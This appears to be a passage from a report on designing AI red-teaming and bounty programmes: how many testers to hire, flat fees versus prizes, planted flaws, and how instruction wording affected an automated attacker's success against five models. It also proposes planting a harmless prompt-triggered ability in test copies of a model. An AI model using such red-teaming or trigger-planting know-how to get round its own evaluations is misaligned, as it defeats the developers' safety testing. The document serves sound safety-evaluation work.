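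If the invitees did start, the problem lies in what they could do or in what happened to their reports. Reduced access may not affect the counts, so the developer has to check which versions of the model each tester could use, and with what tools. Causes can also occur together. For instance, if the share of skilled invitees who start falls while the number of reports rises, cheap agents may be both crowding people out and overloading the reviewers.

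| Cause | Share of invitees who start | Hours per tester | Duplicates | Time to review a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for a prize | Falls | May fall | Little change, or fewer | Little change |
| Shared responsibility | May fall | Falls, even on a flat fee | Little change, or fewer | Little change |
| AI agents as rivals | Falls among skilled people | May fall among skilled people | Rise if agents use the same tools | Rises if agents send many reports |
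| Fixed budget | Little change | Falls, with more of each tester's time going on learning | May rise, if everyone has time only for the obvious ideas | Little change |
| Report overload | Little change | Little change | Often rise | Rises sharply |
| Less access | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Overlapping search | Little change | Little change | Rise | May rise |

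## Choosing the number, the pay and the rules of entry

A developer can plan a testing programme in seven steps: decide what counts as a finding, estimate how hard the search is, ask what the best testers could earn elsewhere, set the pay, choose the number of testers, decide what to tell them, and monitor what they do. The developer sets the pay before choosing the number because the number depends on the pay. The pay depends on how hard the search is and which testers the developer most needs to keep.

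### Decide what counts as a finding

Organizers need to choose the number and pay of testers more carefully when searching for a single well-hidden capability or universal jailbreak than when running an uplift study or looking for many different jailbreaks.

The developer should also put a rough dollar value, W, on learning about the danger before release. If W is $1 million and the capability exists, raising P by one percentage point is worth $10,000. If there is only a 30% chance that the capability exists, the same rise is worth $3,000.

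### Estimate the difficulty and the search cost

Gersbach and colleagues suggest that a sponsor might estimate each tester's finding probability, q, from past performance. The record has to include people who searched and found nothing, and it will usually be short. If 3 of 20 comparable testers found something similar, the best guess for q is 15%, but any value from about 3% to 38% is plausible. With ten testers, P could then be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Even if all 20 had failed, q could plausibly be as high as 14%. A developer should therefore check its plan against both a low and a high value of q.

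To learn about search costs, the developer can offer different flat fees to randomly chosen testers and count who accepts. The share who accept $1,000 estimates F(1,000), the chance that a tester's search cost is $1,000 or less. If 40% accept $1,000 and 80% accept $2,000, doubling the fee doubles participation, as it would if search costs were spread evenly from zero. With costs spread that way, extra invitees can lower P only if q is above about 0.715. If hardly anyone accepts $1,800 and almost everyone accepts $2,000, extra invitees can lower P at much lower values of q.

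### Ask what the best testers could earn elsewhere

A specialist who needs 20 hours for a search and could earn $200 an hour elsewhere gives up $4,000. A flat fee of $4,000 covers that loss no matter how many others take part. A prize that only one finder can win has to be much larger and grow with the number of rivals. In the table, the specialist has a 20% chance of success and each rival has a 10% chance.

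| Rivals who search | Smallest prize that makes the search worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 |
| 9 | $30,700 |
| 49 | $100,500 |

A single $50,000 prize, the amount OpenAI now offers for each model in its biological bounty, would attract this specialist if there were nine such rivals, but not if there were 49. The prize and the fee are not directly comparable, because the developer pays a prize only if somebody succeeds. The developer should still ask each of its few best candidates what they would need to take part.

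### Choose how to pay

The earlier example of a strong tester (40% chance of success, $30 search cost) and many weak ones (5% and $2 each) shows what different remedies cost. With 20 weak testers and no strong one, the probability that everyone misses the capability is 0.95^20, or 0.358, so P is 64.2%. Adding the strong tester lowers the probability that everyone misses to 0.6 × 0.358, or 0.215, which raises P to 78.5%.

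Under a $100 bounty, the strong tester's chance of winning is 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^21)/(0.05 × 21), or 0.251. The expected reward is about $25, which is less than the cost of the search, so the strong tester stays out. A $120 bounty raises the expected reward to $30.15, just enough to cover that cost.

| Arrangement | P | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 bounty, open to all | 64.2% | $100 × 0.642 = $64 |
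| $120 bounty, open to all | 78.5% | $120 × 0.785 = $94 |
| $75 for every tester who finds the capability | 78.5% | $75 × (0.4 + 20 × 0.05) = $105 |
| $30 fee for the strong tester, $100 bounty for the others only | 78.5% | $30 + $100 × 0.642 = $94 |
| $5 fee for the strong tester, $100 bounty open to all | 78.5% | $5 + $100 × 0.785 = $83 |
| Flat fees for all 21 testers | 78.5% | $30 + 20 × $2 = $70 |
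| $30 fee for the strong tester, nobody else | 40.0% | $30 |

The $120 bounty and the $30 fee cost the same, but the fee is much safer because the strong tester stays however many others join. With the $120 bounty, a 21st weak tester would cut the strong tester's expected reward to $29.52, so the strong tester would leave and P would fall to 65.9%. The $5 fee is cheaper because the strong tester already expects $25 from the bounty, but like the $120 bounty, it works only if the developer knows how many other testers will join.

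Paying every finder also protects the strong tester from rivals, but it gives testers a reason to share a finding so they can all claim the money. Flat fees for everybody cost least in theory, but the developer would have to check that 20 strangers had each done $2 worth of work, and checking could easily cost more than the work. A bounty avoids that problem because it pays nothing to people who don't search. A sensible compromise is to pay fees to the few specialists whose work the developer can check and keep the bounty for everyone else.

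The arrangement with a $30 fee costs $30 more than the $100 bounty alone and raises P by 14.3 percentage points. It is worthwhile if the developer values the discovery at more than about $210.

Gersbach and colleagues mention that withholding the bounty if the paid expert finds the object would reduce the cost. The bounty would have to rise to $104 to keep all 20 weak testers searching, but the total expected cost would fall from $94 to $70. The weak testers would need to trust the developer not to credit the expert with something they found. An independent body that receives and dates every report could give them that assurance.

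### Set the size of the prize

If the developer does use a prize, its best size depends on how many people it invites. Gersbach and colleagues find the best prize by first choosing the entry threshold, c, that gives the sponsor the greatest expected gain. If that threshold lies inside the range of costs, it solves

W × q × (1 − qF(c))^(n−1) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where f(c) is the density of testers with search costs close to c. The left side is the value of one more searcher, who matters only if everyone else misses. The right side is what it costs to attract that searcher: their own search cost, plus the extra money that a higher prize gives to people who would have searched anyway.

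The next table applies this to a discovery worth $100,000, a q of 0.1 and search costs spread evenly between $0 and $4,000.

| Invited | Best prize | P | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | 10% | $4,000 |
| 2 | $42,100 | 19% | $8,000 |
| 5 | $41,300 | 37% | $15,100 |
| 10 | $35,900 | 50% | $17,900 |
| 20 | $29,900 | 63% | $18,900 |

The best prize first rises and then falls as the list of invitees grows. Going from ten invitees to twenty adds 13 percentage points to P for about $1,000 more, because a longer list contains more people with low search costs. The extra money is well spent if the developer can review the additional reports and give everyone the same access.

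For a very large crowd in which everyone has some real search cost, Gersbach and colleagues derive a formula for the best prize:

V = W × c × ln(Wq/c) / (Wq − c),

where c is now the lowest search cost of anyone in the crowd. At that prize, P is 1 − c/(Wq). Suppose q is 0.1 and the lowest cost is $2,000. A $25,000 bounty, which holds P to 37%, is then the right size only for a discovery worth about $32,000. If the discovery is worth $1 million, the best prize is about $80,000 and P is 98%. These figures assume independent searches and testers who care only about money. Even so, a developer worried about a catastrophic capability should suspect that a bounty of $25,000 is too small.

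### Offer one prize or several

Gersbach and colleagues prove that, when there is a single hidden object, testers search most if all the prize money goes to one finder. A second prize is paid only if at least two testers find the object, so it adds less to a tester's expected reward than the same money added to the first prize. Testers search least when the money is split equally into as many prizes as there are invited testers.

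A sponsor may still gain by splitting the money into two prizes, because it often won't have to pay the second. In one of their examples, an object is worth $2,000 to the sponsor, and two invitees, with search costs spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, are certain to find it if they search. A single $1,000 prize gives a P of 89% and a gain of $889 after the payout. Prizes of $750 and $250 lower P to 84% but raise the gain to $960. A single prize of $857 would give the same P and gain, so splitting the money has no advantage over offering a smaller single prize. By the same equations, if the object is worth at least $4,000, the sponsor gains most by offering the whole $1,000 as one prize.

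*Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) supports offering several prizes instead when people know how good their entry would be and prizes go to the best entries. Suppose the prize money is 100 times the cost of entering. With a single prize, an average of only about 4.6 people from a very large pool would enter, because the rest would know they had almost no chance of winning. Ninety equal prizes would attract more than 52. Several prizes therefore suit a developer who wants a range of severe jailbreaks from people who already have something to submit, while one prize suits a search for a single capability that no entrant can be sure of finding.

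### Plant a flaw to reward searching

A developer can also reward searching by planting a flaw. Gersbach and colleagues propose adding an artificial bug to software that may also contain real ones, and offering a separate prize for finding it. Anyone who searches then has a chance at both prizes. The planted bug helps the sponsor only by attracting people who might find a real one. One planted bug is enough, because prize money always attracts the most searching when the sponsor puts it on the easiest planted bug.

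In their example, there is a 50% chance that a real bug exists, and each of two invitees would find it half the time if they searched. Finding the bug is worth $2,000 to the sponsor, each invitee's search cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and the sponsor can promise no more than $500 in total. If the sponsor offers the whole $500 for the real bug, each invitee searches with probability 12%, and P is also 12%. By the model's equations, the sponsor does best by offering about $340 for the real bug and $160 for a planted one that every searcher finds. Each invitee then searches with probability 22%, and P rises to 21%.

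This improvement raises the sponsor's expected payout from $29 to $99. Planting a bug helps here because most of the $500 would otherwise go unspent. If the sponsor could promise more than about $940, it could attract just as much searching by raising the prize for the real bug.

A developer can also use a planted flaw to reward skilled testers without knowing who they are. In the example with 20 weak testers, a $5 prize for finding a planted flaw that only the strong tester could find would serve the same purpose as the $5 fee.

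Planted flaws can also help a developer estimate how many people are really searching. Suppose half of all serious searchers would find the planted flaw, and six people report it. Then about twelve people are probably searching, and if each has a one-in-ten chance of finding the real capability, P is about 72%. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest first reviewing reports from people who found the planted flaw, which could help a developer with a long backlog.

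Testers may suspect a sponsor of calling a real finding "planted" to pay the smaller prize. The sponsor can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic commitment at the start, which fixes the description of the planted bug without revealing it, and opening the commitment at the end. A zero-knowledge proof would also show from the start that the bug exists, without revealing where it is. A notary's statement is a simpler alternative.

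All of this concerns software, where adding a bug means changing a few lines of code. To plant an ability in an AI model, a developer would probably have to train a separate copy, and the training might alter other abilities or leave traces that make the planted one easier to find than a real one. Planting a harmless ability in a test copy is therefore more promising for measuring testers than as a bonus in the search for a real danger.

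### Choose the number

The probability that the nth tester finds a capability the other n − 1 missed is q(1 − q)^(n−1). If the developer pays each tester a flat fee, it should keep hiring as long as that probability, multiplied by W and by the chance that the capability exists, is greater than the fee. The table assumes a q of 0.1 and a fee of $2,000.

| Value of the discovery | Testers to hire if the capability certainly exists | P | Testers to hire if there is a 30% chance that it exists | P |
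|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 16 | 81% | 4 | 34% |
| $1 million | 38 | 98% | 26 | 94% |
| $10 million | 59 | Over 99% | 48 | Over 99% |

These numbers are far larger than the handful of organisations developers usually hire. They are too high if testers share the same methods. Hiring in stages saves money. If the capability exists and the developer hires up to 38 testers one at a time, stopping at the first success, it will hire 9.8 on average. There may not be time for that before release, but even two or three stages would help.

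A developer offering a prize should first compare q with the critical value for its testers' cost distribution. If q is lower, the developer doesn't need to keep the list short to prevent crowding out among similar testers, though review time and secrecy may still be reasons to do so. If q is higher, paying a flat fee avoids the risk of crowding out.

### Restrict or divide the field

Some organisers admit only the most able applicants. Two papers analyse this using almost identical models. In both, the person who makes the most effort wins, and those admitted know only that they made the shortlist. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) concludes that everyone tries hardest when the organiser admits all applicants. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the strongest contestant tries hardest when the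 organiser admits only two.

A case with three applicants and two places supports the second conclusion. A contestant who gets one of the places learns that at least one of the other two applicants is weaker, but Sun and colleagues treat being admitted as if it revealed nothing about the others' abilities. With abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a $100 prize, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives 77 units of effort for the most able possible contestant when two of the three are admitted, compared with 67 when all three compete.

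But their formula fails for larger groups of applicants. If the organiser admits the best two of five, the formula predicts that the most able contestant will make $113 worth of effort to win $100, even though they would do better by making no effort. Liu and colleagues check that effort is never negative and that it rises with ability, but these checks do not rule out this case. Their claim that the benefit of a two-person shortlist keeps growing with the number of applicants therefore cannot be right.

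Neither paper gives a developer a good reason to cut its list of testers to two. Both also describe contests in which the person who tries hardest always wins, whereas success in a search depends partly on luck. Gersbach and colleagues raise the opposite idea of admitting only newcomers, who might be more willing to search if no established experts were competing, but they do not analyse it. If the developer knows who its strongest tester is, paying that person a fee is safer than trying to work out how many weaker rivals they will tolerate.

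Organisers can also divide testers into separate contests. Levy, Aumann and Sarne (2025), in *Contest Partitioning in Binary Contests*, study people who know the quality of their entry and decide only whether to submit it. Suppose entering costs $10, there are four candidates, and the organiser wants the better half of all possible candidates to enter. In a single contest, someone of exactly median quality wins only if the other three stay out, which has a one-in-eight chance, so the prize must be $80. The organiser pays it unless all four stay out, for an expected cost of $75. In a contest between two people, the same person wins half the time, so a $20 prize is enough. Two such contests cost the organiser $30 on average and attract the same people.

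Splitting a contest as far as possible leaves one entrant in each, and Levy and colleagues point out that this is the same as hiring that person. In their example with four people, this is the best arrangement for an organiser who benefits from every entry, as long as running separate contests costs little. But hiring loses one advantage of competition, which is that people who know their work is poor stay away.

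Splitting testers into separate contests does not bring the same saving in a search for a hidden capability, where testers do not know in advance whether they will succeed. In the crowdsearch equations, the expected payout is the expected number of searchers times the entry threshold, whether the testers are in one contest or ten. Splitting can still protect a specialist from competition. In the strong-and-weak example, a separate $75 prize that only the strong tester could win would be worth $30 to them, enough to cover the cost of the search however many weak testers competed for the other prize.

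### Decide what to tell testers

Testers who don't know how many rivals they have must guess, and the best ones may guess too high. With five weak rivals, the strong tester would expect $35 from the $100 bounty and would search. If they mistakenly believed there were 30, they would expect about $21 and stay away. A developer should therefore announce how many people it has invited, how many have started and how many awards are left. It shouldn't hide the number even if the number would put specialists off, because they may find out and distrust the next invitation.

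Research on disclosure does not settle how much this matters. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) finds that equilibrium behaviour changes little if contestants learn the number of competitors after choosing a contest but before choosing their effort. They adjust their effort to the number, but their expected prize stays the same. A specialist needs the number before deciding whether to join a bounty. *Costly information providing in binary contests* covers people who decide only whether to enter, but it studies an organiser who may have to pay for information before passing it on.

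Assigning areas to named testers removes the guesswork. Suppose a capability is equally likely to lie in any of ten areas, such as ten kinds of laboratory task, and a tester who searches the right area finds it half the time. If ten testers each pick an area at random, some areas get several testers and others get none, and P is 40%. With one tester assigned to each area, P is 50%. If only the assigned tester can win an area's $25,000 prize, each tester expects $1,250 instead of about $1,000, and other testers' searches can't reduce that amount. Each tester also knows that nobody else will search their area if they don't.

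The list of areas may be incomplete. If the capability has a one-in-five chance of lying outside all ten, P for the assigned testers falls to 40%. The developer should therefore leave some testers free to look anywhere, preferably for a flat fee.

Giving testers exclusive turns works in a similar way. Suppose ten testers each have a one-in-ten chance of finding a capability, searching costs each of them $2,000, and the prize is $25,000. If they all decide at once, only five can search without expecting to lose money, and P is 41%. If they take turns, with the prize open to one person at a time, each has an expected prize of $2,500, so all ten are willing to search, and P is 65%. Turns take longer, though, and each failure makes the remaining testers less sure that the capability exists. If they start out 90% sure, the ninth will no longer think it worth searching, and P is 57%.

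The wording of the instructions can matter too. Feffer and colleagues rewrote instructions from five real exercises to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, then gave all 45 versions to the same AI attacker. It made 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than descriptions in between. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined it. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as attacker and target.

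No people took part in these simulations, so a developer should try different instructions on a few human testers before relying on the result. Changing the instructions costs far less than hiring more people and may raise q for everybody. Feffer and colleagues point out that instructions limit which harms an exercise can uncover, so the developer should publish them with the results.

### Monitor the programme and test for crowding

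The developer should decide in advance how it will respond to the warning signs described earlier. For example, it could offer specialists a fee instead of a prize if fewer than half have started after a week, or stop inviting people when the review queue exceeds what its staff can check before release. Inviting testers in batches gives the developer time to make these changes.

A developer could measure crowding directly by planting a harmless ability in test copies of a model, such as reading an invented code that the model recognises only in prompts of a certain form. It would first pay some testers a flat fee to look for the ability, to estimate q without competition. It would then pair other testers by skill and randomly assign one of each pair to a group of five and the other to a group of fifty, with the same prize for each group. Each group would have its own code, so that a leak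 from one could not spoil the others. The developer would tell everyone the true size of their group and record who started, how many hours they worked and who found the ability.

The share of testers who start is the easiest result to measure. With about 95 people in each condition, or 19 groups of five and two groups of fifty, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. If participation fell by that much, and each person who started had a one-in-ten chance of success, a $25,000 prize for each group would lead to expected payouts of about $170,000. A smaller prize would be cheaper, but the experiment would then show only how testers respond to a smaller prize.

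A fall from 60% to 40% in the share who start would be clear evidence of crowding out, but the larger group would still be far more likely to succeed, with P at 87% for fifty invitees and 27% for five. Fifty invitees would do worse than five only if the share who start fell below about 6%, and ten would do worse than five only if it fell below about 30%.

Running the same comparison with flat fees would separate the effect of competition for money from that of shared responsibility. The developer should also analyse specialists separately, since a small average fall could hide the loss of the few people most likely to succeed. If there are not 95 suitable virologists for each condition, the developer could invite the same specialists to several rounds with different group sizes and compare each person's decisions across rounds.
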